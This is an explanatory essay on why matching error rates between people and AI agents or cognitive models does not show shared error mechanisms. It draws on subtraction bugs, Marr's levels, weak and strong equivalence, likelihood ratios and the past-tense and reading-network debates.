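# Matching Human Error Rates Without Matching Human Error Mechanisms

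## What is the difference between how often, where and why a system errs?

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) planted manipulative designs on real consumer websites and found that people avoided 67.5% of them, while the best of five AI agents avoided 68.3%. The researchers suggested, with several cautions, that agents might stand in for people when designers and regulators test such pages.

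An agent and human shoppers can have the same error rate for different reasons. The agent might miss a hidden fee because it handles the page much as a hurried shopper does, in which case results from tests on agents would apply to people. Or it might miss the fee because of a quirk of its software, in which case the matching error rates would be a coincidence.

An error rate is the share of cases that a system or person gets wrong, whatever the cause. An error pattern is a more detailed record of which items they get wrong, what wrong answers they give, and under which conditions. An error mechanism is the internal process that produces the error. Researchers can work out the rate and the pattern from recorded answers, but they usually can't observe the mechanism and have to infer it.

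It is especially hard to tell why a language model errs. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Developers train it on text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions. Nobody writes its procedure line by line, so nobody can simply read its code to find out why it gave a wrong answer. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, over many steps. An agent with a browser, for example, reads a page, clicks or types, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task or gives up.

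### Two pupils with the same score

School subtraction is an easier place to start because its procedures are short enough to write out. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted to explain pupils' mistakes, not just identify them as an ordinary marked test does. They thought many wrong answers come from a faulty procedure that the child follows faithfully. They called such a fault a bug, borrowing the term from programming.

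Suppose two pupils make different mistakes in subtraction. Pupil A always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top. Pupil B borrows, adding ten to a top digit that is too small, but forgets to reduce the next column by one. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, list both mistakes in a catalogue of subtraction bugs that they and their colleagues drew from several thousand pupils' tests.

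| Problem | Correct answer | Pupil A | Pupil B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 52 − 27 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 63 − 27 | 36 | 44 | 46 |
| 81 − 38 | 43 | 57 | 53 |
| 1437 − 284 | 1153 | 1253 | 1253 |
| 15300 − 9522 | 5778 | 14222 | 16888 |

On 52 − 27, pupils A and B both write 35. A got the 5 by taking 2 from 7, and B got it by taking 7 from 12. Neither reduced the tens column, so the tens digit of both answers is one too high. The same thing happens on every two-digit problem that needs borrowing, and longer problems that need borrowing also come out wrong for both pupils. They get every other problem right. On any subtraction test, they will therefore have the same error rate and get the same problems wrong. Only their wrong answers can differ, and sometimes those match too.

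Suppose the top digit of a column, *t*, is smaller than the bottom digit, *b*. Pupil A writes *b* − *t*, and pupil B writes 10 + *t* − *b*. These are equal only when *b* − *t* = 5. Of the 45 pairs of digits in which the bottom one is larger, five have that gap (0 and 5, 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9). If a teacher picks such pairs at random, the pupils will write the same digit in one column in nine, on average. A teacher who set only 52 − 27, 61 − 36 and 84 − 49 would get identical answers from both pupils, but could tell them apart by adding 63 − 27.

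Other pupils could also get ten out of twenty. One might know the procedure but let attention wander, so that the errors are scattered over both sorts of problems. Brown and VanLehn call such unintended errors slips. Another might have exactly the same habit as A, and would then give the same answers as A, digit for digit, on this test and next week's. Someone trying out a new lesson could use that pupil in place of A, but not the careless pupil or B.

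*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), the technical report that preceded the 1978 paper, gives an example of a teacher mistaking a pupil like A for one like B. A pupil named Max subtracts 284 from 1437 and gets an answer ending in 253 instead of 153. The instructor tells him that he forgot to take 1 from the 4 in the hundreds column when he borrowed. This is a reasonable diagnosis, because 8 − 3 and 13 − 8 are both 5, so pupil B would have written the same answer. But Max always takes the smaller digit from the larger and has never borrowed. He doesn't understand what the instructor means and decides that he must be very stupid. The instructor, seeing that the help has had no effect, comes to the same conclusion.

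The two habits may also have different causes. Brown and VanLehn proposed that a child whose procedure lacks a step will sometimes get stuck and improvise a way around the obstacle, which they call a repair. On this account, A's procedure has no borrowing step, so A gets stuck at a 3 over a 7 and swaps the digits. (Another child stuck at the same place may abandon the problem, and that bug is also in the catalogue.) B's procedure lacks only the instruction to reduce the next column, so B never gets stuck and has no occasion to notice the mistake. B might need only a reminder about one step, whereas A has to learn what borrowing is. Brown and VanLehn presented the theory as work in progress, with known inadequacies in its account of how the incomplete procedures arise, but the difference in teaching doesn't depend on that part of the theory.

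### The task, the procedure and the material

The usual framework for separating these questions comes from the vision researcher David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level is the algorithm it uses and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The bottom level is the physical material that carries out the algorithm.

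Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices because addition fits what shoppers and shops expect of a bill: the order of the goods makes no difference, buying nothing costs nothing, and a refund cancels a purchase. It typically uses the procedure children learn, adding decimal digits from the right and carrying when a column exceeds 9. The register is made of wires and transistors, but a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure in different material.

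The reverse can also happen, with the same task and material but different procedures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, mention two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort. Suppose each has to sort the list 5, 2, 8, 1. Quicksort picks one number, say the 5, moves the smaller numbers (2 and 1) to one side of it and the larger (8) to the other, and then sorts each side the same way. Mergesort keeps cutting the list in half until it has only single numbers. It then joins them, first into 2, 5 and 1, 8, and then into one list, always taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Both programs return 1, 2, 5, 8. They return identical lists for any other set of numbers too, and both can run on the same computer chip.

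Changing the conditions can therefore distinguish Quicksort from Mergesort even though their outputs are the same. One version of Quicksort always picks the first number and moves smaller numbers ahead of it. If a list of 1,000 different numbers is already in order, there are no smaller numbers to move, so each pass puts only one number in its final place and the sort takes 499,500 comparisons. Mergesort needs about 5,000. With a tight time limit, this Quicksort would begin to fail on the lists that look easiest. On a computer short of memory, Mergesort might fail instead, because its usual form needs room for a second copy of the list.

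Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they reach the limits of their performance or lack critical information. He used this in his research. He and Tomaso Poggio had devised two procedures by which the brain might combine the images from the two eyes. Evidence mainly from perception experiments persuaded them that the brain used something roughly like the second procedure rather than the first. Behaviour can therefore count for or against a proposed mechanism, provided that researchers test conditions in which the candidate mechanisms should behave differently.

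Most of the errors in the subtraction example belong to Marr's middle level, because A and B have the same task and the same sort of brain but use different procedures. Error mechanisms can also belong to the other two levels. A tired pupil's slips may have more to do with the brain itself, and a pupil who misreads a minus sign as a plus is working on the wrong task.

### What depends on the mechanism

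An error rate depends on the conditions in which it is measured. Suppose the school switches to worksheets with a small box above each column for writing the reduced digit after borrowing. B would probably improve. A, who never borrows, would leave the boxes empty and make the same errors as before, so their error rates, which had matched on every earlier test, would no longer match.

Brown and colleagues met a pupil who, whenever a column in a sum came to ten or more, wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. The same fault turned up in his multiplication. For a good part of the school year, his teacher took his arithmetic errors to be random. A word problem then called for 2975 + 1828. He set the sum up correctly and added in his usual way: 5 and 8 make 13, so write 1; 7 and 2 make 9; 9 and 8 make 17, so write 1; 2 and 1 make 3. His answer was 3191, where the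 correct one is 4803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. Anyone who knew about the fault could have predicted 3191 exactly, and would have known that extra practice in reading word problems would not fix it.

The same argument applies to shoppers and agents, whose near-equal percentages could have different causes or a shared one. Suppose people miss a hidden fee because they are in a hurry, while agents miss it because their instructions don't mention fees. Making every checkout page pause for ten seconds might then help people but not agents, and a regulator who tested the pause only on agents would reject a remedy that works for people. Suppose instead that both miss the fee because the link to it is small and grey. A larger link would then help both, and an inexpensive test on agents would give the regulator the correct answer.

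### From wrong answers back to their cause

Brown and colleagues built a computer model that could infer a pupil's faulty procedure from the pupil's answers. It represented subtraction as a network of small procedures, such as looking up a subtraction fact, borrowing, or writing a digit, and included faulty versions of them, or bugs. The computer could swap in these bugs, singly or in combination, run the whole test, and note which of them reproduced the pupil's answers. Brown and VanLehn accepted a bug as a diagnosis only if it generated the pupil's answers to an entire test. Such a diagnosis predicts both which problems the pupil will get wrong and which digits the pupil will write, which a score alone could not do.

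Whether wrong answers reveal the rule behind them depends on the choice of problems. One student teacher, practising on a simulated pupil, asked for 23 + 6 and 81 + 8 and got 236 and 818. He concluded that the pupil writes the bottom number after the top one. For a later problem, with 8 on top and 12 below, he predicted 812, but the pupil answered 128. The actual rule was to attach the single-digit number to the end of the other. His earlier problems could not distinguish the two rules because they all had the shorter number at the bottom.

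The method also did not work for everyone. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992; a different Burton) observed that diagnostic programs of this kind had failed with roughly half of the children. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* (Young and O'Shea, 1981) describes a rival model, which was tested on more than 1,500 problems that ten-year-olds had done. It accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that did not come from misremembered number facts. It also offered a simpler explanation of the errors that Brown and Burton had analysed, so the same wrong answers now had two explanations. These results are sobering because subtraction uses only ten digits, has one correct answer per problem and follows a procedure that schools teach explicitly.

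Some pairs of faults can't be told apart by any choice of problems. Suppose one pupil adds each column without carrying, then writes the total number of carries at the front of the answer. Another pupil carries, but puts the 1 in front of the next digit instead of adding it, so that a 3 becomes 13. Both answer 174 to 38 + 46. Brown and colleagues point out that the two faults yield the same answers on every problem, a relation known as weak equivalence. A teacher would have to watch the pupils work to find out which fault each one has.

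## Can matching behaviour show that two systems work the same way?

A teacher can't use answers to tell the two carrying faults apart, however many sums she sets. The mathematician Alan Turing nevertheless proposed judging machines by their answers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. If the judge can't tell, the machine passes, whatever goes on inside it. Turing pointed out that people already credit one another with thought in a similar way, since nobody can look into anyone else's mind.

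### A machine that looks up its answers

One weakness of the game is the judge. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a program of about two hundred lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. It imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words, so any remark containing "father" drew a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

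Block, a philosopher, therefore offered his opponents a better definition of intelligence, one that doesn't depend on a judge. It defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He then described a machine that meets this definition but has, in his words, "the intelligence of a toaster".

A person can type only so many strings of letters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Imagine a huge team of programmers going through them all and keeping those in which the second speaker makes sense. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might ask each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, the machine finds conversations that begin with those three lines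 and prints the fourth, continuing this way for the full hour.

Suppose the programmers know Aunt Bertha well enough to predict her mistakes too. She mixes up two cousins because their names sound alike, and the machine makes the same mistake because a programmer typed the wrong name into its list. A bad night's sleep would change Bertha's mistakes but not the machine's, because its list would stay the same.

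Block makes a similar point with a chess player named Jones, who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. Jones seems brilliant, but he couldn't play at all without the second board. If one grandmaster blunders, Jones makes the same blunder on the other board, and has no reason of his own for it.

The obvious objection to the conversation machine is its size. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences in an hour-long conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a definition, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even possible. This is a fair answer about definitions, but it gives no reason to suspect that a real chatbot stores 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A machine could,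 however, pass a twenty-question quiz with a list of only twenty entries.

One could also amend the definition to require that the replies come without an astronomically large search. Block thinks this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects his conclusion on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

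Block accepts that creatures built differently from people can think. He imagines Martians who behave just like humans but reason differently. For example, one species might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while the other first translates them into an artificial logical language. Block says it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent. But a human and a Martian could both be intelligent and still fall for the same bad argument for different reasons, the human because a word is ambiguous and the Martian because the translation dropped a "not". Deciding whether both can think would not establish why each made the error.

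### The same answers by the same steps

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave this distinction its usual names. Two systems are weakly equivalent if their outputs always match. The two carrying faults are an example, and Aunt Bertha and a perfect list of her replies would be another. Two systems are strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn called a system's set of basic operations its functional architecture.

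The basic operations matter because a step in one system may be a whole procedure in another. One calculator might have multiplication built in, while another works out 6 × 7 by adding 7 six times. The instruction "multiply 6 by 7" describes both, but in the second it hides several additions, each of which can go wrong. Pylyshyn argued in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition* (1984), that a model of the mind must not hide steps in this way. If people pass through intermediate states that the model skips, the model is at best weakly equivalent to them.

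Pylyshyn therefore looked for evidence of steps. Researchers can ask people to think aloud while they solve a problem, and record their hand and eye movements. He warned that people miss some of their own steps and make up others afterwards, so a report that mentions no steps doesn't prove there were none. Errors can also provide evidence of steps. He cited the work on subtraction bugs, which used neither spoken reports nor timings, as an indirect way of finding many small operations in what looks like a simple skill.

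Response times may also help show which of two procedures people use, if the procedures need different amounts of work as a problem grows. In experiments by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, people memorised a short list of digits and then judged whether a new digit was on it. Their response times rose linearly with the length of the list, and Sternberg inferred that they checked its items one at a time. However, a process that checks every item at once can also slow down as the list grows, if the items share a limited capacity. Dawson uses these experiments in *Cognitive Architectures* to illustrate how psychologists can infer different processes from the same results.

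Pylyshyn's other test is whether an operation changes in a logical way with what a person knows or wants. A basic operation should not, though it may change with fatigue or drugs. He called this property cognitive impenetrability. In one optical illusion, for example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. By contrast, a shopper who overlooks a fee because she trusts the shop may look for it once she is told that the shop is dishonest.

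All this evidence can show that an operation has smaller parts, but not that the smallest parts have been found. Pylyshyn declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions for strong equivalence, partly because several of the methods he relied on had not existed twenty-five years earlier, or nobody had understood their use. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues more pessimistically that neither processing times nor spoken reports can decide between rival models unless the models' states correspond to types of brain state.

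### Pictures, descriptions and mimicry

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about what people have in mind when they picture something. Some thought it was like a picture, an array of points in space. Others, including Pylyshyn, thought it was an abstract description, like a list of statements about lines and angles. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data, even with response times, could not show which view was right.

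His proof divides any model into a kind of representation and three kinds of process. Encoding, *E*, turns what a person sees into an internal representation, *I*. Transformation, *T*, turns one representation into another. Decoding, *D*, turns a representation into a response. Suppose that a rival theory uses a different kind of representation, and that a translation *f* pairs each *I* with a counterpart of its own, *f*(*I*). Suppose also that a reverse translation, *f*⁻¹, recovers *I* from its counterpart, and that the rival encodes everything a person sees as the counterpart of what *E* would produce. Anderson then defined the rival's processes like this:

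*T*\*(*f*(*I*)) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*I*)))) = *f*(*T*(*I*))

*D*\*(*f*(*I*)) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*I*))) = *D*(*I*)

The rival translates its representation back into the original model's, does what the original model does, and translates the result forward again. Every step in one model has a matching step in the other, and both end in the same response, so any error that arises in *T* also arises in *T*\*.

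Anderson's example was an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. They generally take longer the further it is from upright. A picture model can explain this by turning an array of dots a little at a time. If each turn covers 10 degrees and takes 50 milliseconds, a letter tilted by 90 degrees needs nine turns, or 450 milliseconds. A description model holds a list of the letter's lines, with one number for the angle of the letter's axis. If it changes that number by 10 every 50 milliseconds, it also takes 450 milliseconds, so nobody could tell the two models apart by their response times.

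In both the description model and the array model, gradual change is an extra assumption about the process and doesn't follow from the kind of representation. Changing the description model's number in small steps may seem contrived, since a computer can subtract 90 as easily as 10. Anderson answered that slow changes to a number are no more arbitrary than slow turns of an array. He was right about arrays in a computer, because a program can also turn one by 90 degrees in a single operation.

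The proof also requires the matching steps to take equal time. If the rival actually translates back and forth at every step, it must do each part of the work faster to finish in the same time. Anderson assumed that it could, because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. He thought such translation would seldom be necessary in practice, as in the letter example, where changing one number is enough.

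He thought experiments could still rule models out. If a model makes a wrong prediction, every model equivalent to it is also wrong, so data can eliminate whole families at a time. Simplicity and efficiency might help to decide whether the mind has separate codes for pictures and words. Physiology could in principle settle the rest, though he thought direct evidence from the brain was unlikely. He also shared the feeling that when two models' operations correspond step by step, the difference between them becomes almost meaningless.

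In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, a critique that appeared in a journal the following year, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem does not support these conclusions. He listed several fallacies, including the belief that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. Suppose someone remembers a room only as two statements, that the lamp is left of the sofa and that the sofa is left of the door. A picture of the room would also show whether the lamp is taller than the door, which can't be recovered from the statements. Someone who remembered the picture would therefore fail on different questions from someone who remembered only the statements. Anderson could lengthen the description until it contained everything in the picture, and he did assume that this is always possible. But then the theorem applies only to descriptions as rich as pictures, and doesn't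 cover the theory that people remember a few statements.

Pylyshyn also published a critique in 1979, *Validating Computational Models*, and his 1984 chapter develops the standard he thought models should meet. A modeller who can freely adjust the basic operations for each experiment can fit almost anything, so Pylyshyn wanted independent evidence for those operations, and he wanted them to stay fixed while beliefs, goals and tasks varied. If the mind changes angles by 10 degrees every 50 milliseconds, that operation should appear wherever people deal with angles. The theorem still holds, since a determined modeller could copy behaviour across the whole set of tasks, but this would be much harder to do without obvious special pleading.

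### When a match is evidence

Psychologists often supported a theory by showing that it fitted their data closely. Two of them, Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler, argued in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000) that a close fit means little until the reader knows which results the theory could not have fitted, how precisely the data rule those results out, and whether any of them was likely to occur.

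Suppose a theory attributes a pupil's errors to lapses of attention and lets the modeller choose how often the lapses happen. The theory could fit three, ten or seventeen wrong answers out of twenty, so it gains little support from fitting the ten the pupil actually got wrong. If it instead predicted the lapse rate from, say, how long the pupil had slept, ten wrong answers could have disproved it. A match is also weak evidence when the data are imprecise. If a survey shows only that people's error rate is between 20% and 45%, theories that have nothing in common will all fit the result.

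Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, raise the same worry about Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. No serious theory of memory is consistent with people remembering long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that a network like Centaur could reproduce that pattern as readily as the real one if its training data contained it.

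In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin examined how researchers argue from a network's performance to claims about the brain. Much of this reasoning, they say, affirms the consequent: if the network works as people do, it will behave as they do; it does behave as they do; so it works as they do. The conclusion doesn't follow, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, since someone may have washed it.

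The usual reply to the charge is that a wet street is still evidence of rain, and that the strength of this evidence depends on how often people wash streets. The likelihood ratio measures that strength. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if a rival is true. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

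In the earlier example of the two pupils, A subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and B borrows without reducing the next column. A new pupil, C, has one of these habits, and the teacher at first thinks them equally likely.

| What the teacher learns about C | Chance if C has A's habit | Chance if C has B's habit | Likelihood ratio | Odds that C has A's habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score as A, on the same problems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
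| Same answer as A to 52 − 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Same last digit as A on a random problem that needs borrowing in the units | 1 | 1/9 | 9 | 9 to 1 |
| Same again on another such problem | 1 | 1/9 | 9 | 81 to 1 |

Neither a perfect match in scores nor the answer to 52 − 27 changes the probability that C shares A's habit, because both habits would produce the same result. On random digits the two habits agree only one time in nine, so two matching digits raise that probability from 50% to almost 99%. But if A's habit were so rare that the teacher started with odds of 1 to 100, the same two digits would raise the odds only to 81 to 100, or a probability of about 45%.

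A similar rough calculation works for error rates. Suppose that five AI agents have nothing in common with human shoppers, that their error rates are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and that a researcher counts anything within five points of the human rate as a match. Each agent has a 10% chance of matching, and the chance that at least one of the five matches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Even if a shared mechanism made a match certain, finding at least one match would be only about 2.4 times as likely with a shared mechanism as without one. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, and it would be weaker still if web pages of ordinary difficulty tended to push all error rates towards the middle.

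A likelihood ratio compares only the explanations that somebody has thought of. Anderson's mimic predicts exactly what the original model predicts, so no behaviour can change the odds between them, and a preference for one must rest on something else, such as simplicity. A list of answers is a more practical worry. A list filled in at random would almost never match a person on twenty questions, but one copied from people's answers is certain to match on those questions, so the match is no evidence of shared reasoning. The same caution applies to any system that learned from people's answers to the test, even if it doesn't store them as a list.

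### If no test could tell them apart

Someone may think these worries are overdone, because if two systems behaved alike under every possible test, it is hard to see what could still differ between them or why it would matter. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would know the language as truly as a human does, however different its mechanism. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects rather than by their material, can also find this view attractive. Block imagines a functionalist who learns that a close friend's head contains a crew of tiny operators. The functionalist still thinks the friend is intelligent, because nothing the friend does or would do has changed.

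This position is hard to fault for someone who wants to use an agent in place of people. An agent that matched people on every web page, under every warning, time limit and instruction, would respond as they do to every change in a page. A regulator could test remedies on it and get the right answer each time, however it worked inside. The machine that stores Aunt Bertha's replies would do just as well within its hour, provided that its list covered every condition a researcher might try. Block would still deny that the machine thinks, but it wouldn't need to think for the regulator to use it this way.

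The answer depends on what "every possible test" includes. If it includes physical tests, a brain and a computer will not match, because coffee affects only the brain and a software update affects only the computer. If it includes only what appears on the screen, the two can match on every test and still work differently. That difference will show up in their behaviour as soon as the person loses a night's sleep or someone updates the software.

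More importantly, nobody can run every test, even on the screen. Ten features of a page that can each be present or absent give 1,024 versions of it, before anyone varies the product, the price or the shopper's instructions. An experiment samples a few of these, and the regulator wants to know about the others. To predict responses to the untested pages, she needs some idea of why people and agents respond as they do, which a claim about mechanism supplies. The functionalist's perfect match would make that claim unnecessary because it already includes the untested pages, but a match on forty pages doesn't. It helps if rival explanations predict different responses to those forty pages, as they predicted different answers to 63 − 27 for the two pupils.

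### A standard between weak and strong

Pylyshyn's standard may be too strict to be useful for comparing brains with computers. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that a language model is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain and does not need to, but they also think that matching outputs is not enough. They propose a standard that, in Marr's terms, is coarser than a match in algorithm and finer than a match in outputs. Confusingly, they call it "strong equivalence" and rename Pylyshyn's version "hard". Here "strong" keeps Pylyshyn's meaning.

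Two systems meet the middle grade to the extent that they share seven features of working on a problem. They make attempts and revise them, return to the problem over time, cope with uncertainty, and change course in response to the material they work on. They also judge which problems are worth solving, answer to others who challenge them, and are changed by the work. Each system may realise these features in its own way. To measure them, Richardson and colleagues suggest "process audits", which would give people and machines the same tasks and score how they approach them. One audit would set a problem that has no single answer and check whether the solver notices. Another would introduce new information halfway through and check whether the solver changes course.

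One experiment gives some reason to expect such measures to pick up differences that scores miss. Richardson and colleagues cite this experiment, in which Rmus and colleagues gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and advanced AI agents. Measures of how the participants worked could distinguish people from agents even on tasks where both groups performed equally well.

The seven features are a poor guide to the causes of errors, however. Pupils A and B both work straight down the page, write one answer to each problem, express no doubt and never go back. An audit would give them similar marks, although one has never learned to borrow and the other forgets a single step. Audits can also differ when the errors have the same cause. One shopper compares three shops, changes her mind twice and asks a friend, while another buys the first thing he sees, yet both may miss the same fee because the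 link to it is small and grey.

Richardson and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They devised the grade to measure how much of an intelligent process a system carries out, and they deliberately allow each feature to work differently in different systems. Anyone explaining errors can't ignore those differences, since one of them may be the fault. But the explanation doesn't need to meet Pylyshyn's full standard. If an agent and a shopper both overlook small grey links, they share a cause that matters to a web designer, even if no basic operation in the network resembles one in the brain.

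## Have models of the mind matched human errors for the wrong reasons before?

A child learning English often says "went" for a while, then starts to say "goed", and only later settles on "went" for good. Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped because accuracy falls before it recovers. The traditional explanation was that the child first memorises a few past tenses, then discovers the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely. Children can also produce past tenses they have never heard. If an experimenter gets them to use "rick" as a verb, they tend to say "ricked".

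### From "went" to "goed"

In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a neural network that went through the same stages although nobody had given it a rule. It had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Each unit stood for three sound features in a row, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type. Every input unit had a connection to every output unit, and output unit *i* added up the signals that reached it:

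net*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aⱼwᵢⱼ*

Here *aⱼ* is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 if off, and *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection between the two units. The higher this total was above the output unit's threshold, the more likely the unit was to turn on. During training, the program compared the output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. If a unit had wrongly stayed off, the program slightly strengthened its connections from the active inputs and lowered its threshold. If a unit had wrongly turned on, it did the opposite. All the verbs shared the same connections, so learning "walked" could change what the network did with "come".

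Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. The network did well on the first ten verbs, but from about the 11th round to the 30th, forms such as "gived" and "gaved" were together stronger than the correct "gave". The correct forms then slowly recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

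The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince pointed out in 1988 that the dip began exactly where the training list changed. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first list and 80% of the second. Pinker and Prince looked for a similar shift in the recorded speech of four children and didn't find one. About half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, including the stage when the errors began.

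The evidence from plural nouns was clearer. Only four of the 25 most common nouns for countable objects are irregular, so children never have a period when irregular plurals dominate. Yet a boy named Adam said "feet" nine times, starting at two years and four months, before he first said "foots" at three years and nine months. Something other than a sudden increase in regular words must have caused his error.

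Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that their training exaggerated the abruptness of the change. They argued that a child can learn past tenses only for verbs she already knows in the present, and that her vocabulary grows explosively at some point, which would look abrupt on a scale of years. This is a reasonable defence of a sudden increase in the number of verbs, but it doesn't explain the dip, because the network's dip depended on a change in the proportion of regular verbs, and the children's proportion hardly changed.

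Pinker and Prince also showed that a program with explicit rules could produce a dip. The program they sketched stores every past-tense change in its input as a candidate rule. It scores each candidate by multiplying the number of verbs that support it by how well it fits the verb in question. Suppose the change from "speak" to "spoke" fits 75% of the features of "speak" and one verb supports it, for a score of 0.75. Adding -ed fits only 20% of the features, so when two verbs support it, its score is 0.4 and the program correctly produces "spoke". Once four verbs support -ed, its score is 0.8 and the program switches to "speaked".

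The dip therefore gives little reason to prefer networks to rules. In both programs, a pattern that many verbs support competes with a form that belongs to one verb. Children's errors might come from such a competition too, in which case the network's errors would share a cause with theirs even if its details were wrong. But Pinker and Prince thought it more likely that a young child has not yet worked out which past tense goes with which verb, and so has no pairs to learn a rule from.

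Other errors matched less well. When Rumelhart and McClelland tried the network on verbs it had not met, it gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" as that of "tour", which are not mistakes children make. The network's dip in accuracy on irregular verbs was also deeper than children's. Researchers later examined about 11,500 irregular past tenses in the recorded speech of 69 children and found that the typical child added -ed wrongly in only 2.5% of them. The wrong forms had outnumbered the right ones at one stage in the network, but they never did in the children's speech.

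Supporters of networks responded by building better ones. In *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron*, Plunkett and Marchman trained a network with an extra layer of units on four kinds of change, modelled on pairs such as go/went, hit/hit, sing/sang and walk/walked. The network got individual verbs right, then wrong, then right again, without any sudden change in the training list. This removed the most damaging objection to the original model, and temporary drops in accuracy on single verbs are also closer to what children do.

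By 2002 the two sides were arguing over their conflicting predictions, which McClelland and Patterson set out in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. Pinker's theory has a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for irregular ones. It predicts that children acquire the rule suddenly, that they apply it whatever a verb sounds like or means, and that brain damage can affect the rule alone. The theory that a single network handles both kinds of verb predicts the opposite on all three points. Experiments with invented verbs tested the second prediction. People added -ed to the odd-sounding "ploamph" as reliably as to the ordinary-sounding "plip", whereas the 1986 network's responses depended heavily on how much a new verb resembled those it had been trained on.

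Newer networks can learn the English past tense, but it is still unclear whether children learn it in the same way. In 2018 the computational linguists Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a type of network common in machine translation to read a verb one sound at a time and then write out its past tense. It overcame many of the flaws that Pinker and Prince had found, and it seemed to handle invented verbs much as people do. A year later Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same network repeatedly from different random starting values. How closely it matched people varied from run to run, and even the pooled runs matched them less well than an older rule-based model.

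### Reading words aloud

English spelling is also mostly regular, as in "mint", with many exceptions, such as "pint". Many psychologists thought that readers need two procedures, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland, who had also worked on the past-tense model, built a single network to do both jobs. *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) describes the network's successes and its main failure.

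Seidenberg and McClelland's network had 400 units for spelling, 460 for pronunciation and 200 in between. After about 150,000 training trials on 2,897 one-syllable words, it pronounced all but 77 of them correctly. People take longer to start saying some words than others, but the network took the same time over every word. Seidenberg and McClelland therefore replaced time with an error score, the sum of the squared differences between the network's output and the correct pronunciation. The score was lower for common words than for rare ones and lower for regular words than for exceptions, and an unusual spelling mattered most in rare words. Human reading times show all three effects. The model reproduced findings from more than twenty experiments.

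In 1990, Derek Besner and colleagues tested the network on invented words, which a reader cannot recall from memory. On two published lists, the network got 59% and 51% right, while skilled readers got 94% and 89%. Researchers who believed that reading uses two procedures had predicted this kind of failure. They thought the network had learned something like a list of words and had not mastered the rules of spelling.

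Seidenberg and McClelland replied that the network's answers had been scored more strictly than the readers' answers. Plaut and colleagues, who included both of them, later accepted that the network read invented words badly even after allowing for this. They blamed the way it represented letters and sounds, which spread what it learned about one letter over many units. They gave a new network a code that made the links between letters and sounds more explicit, and it read invented words as well as skilled readers do while still coping with exceptions. The 1989 model's failure had therefore come from a detail of its design and did not prove that people use two procedures, just as the earlier successes had not proved that they use one.

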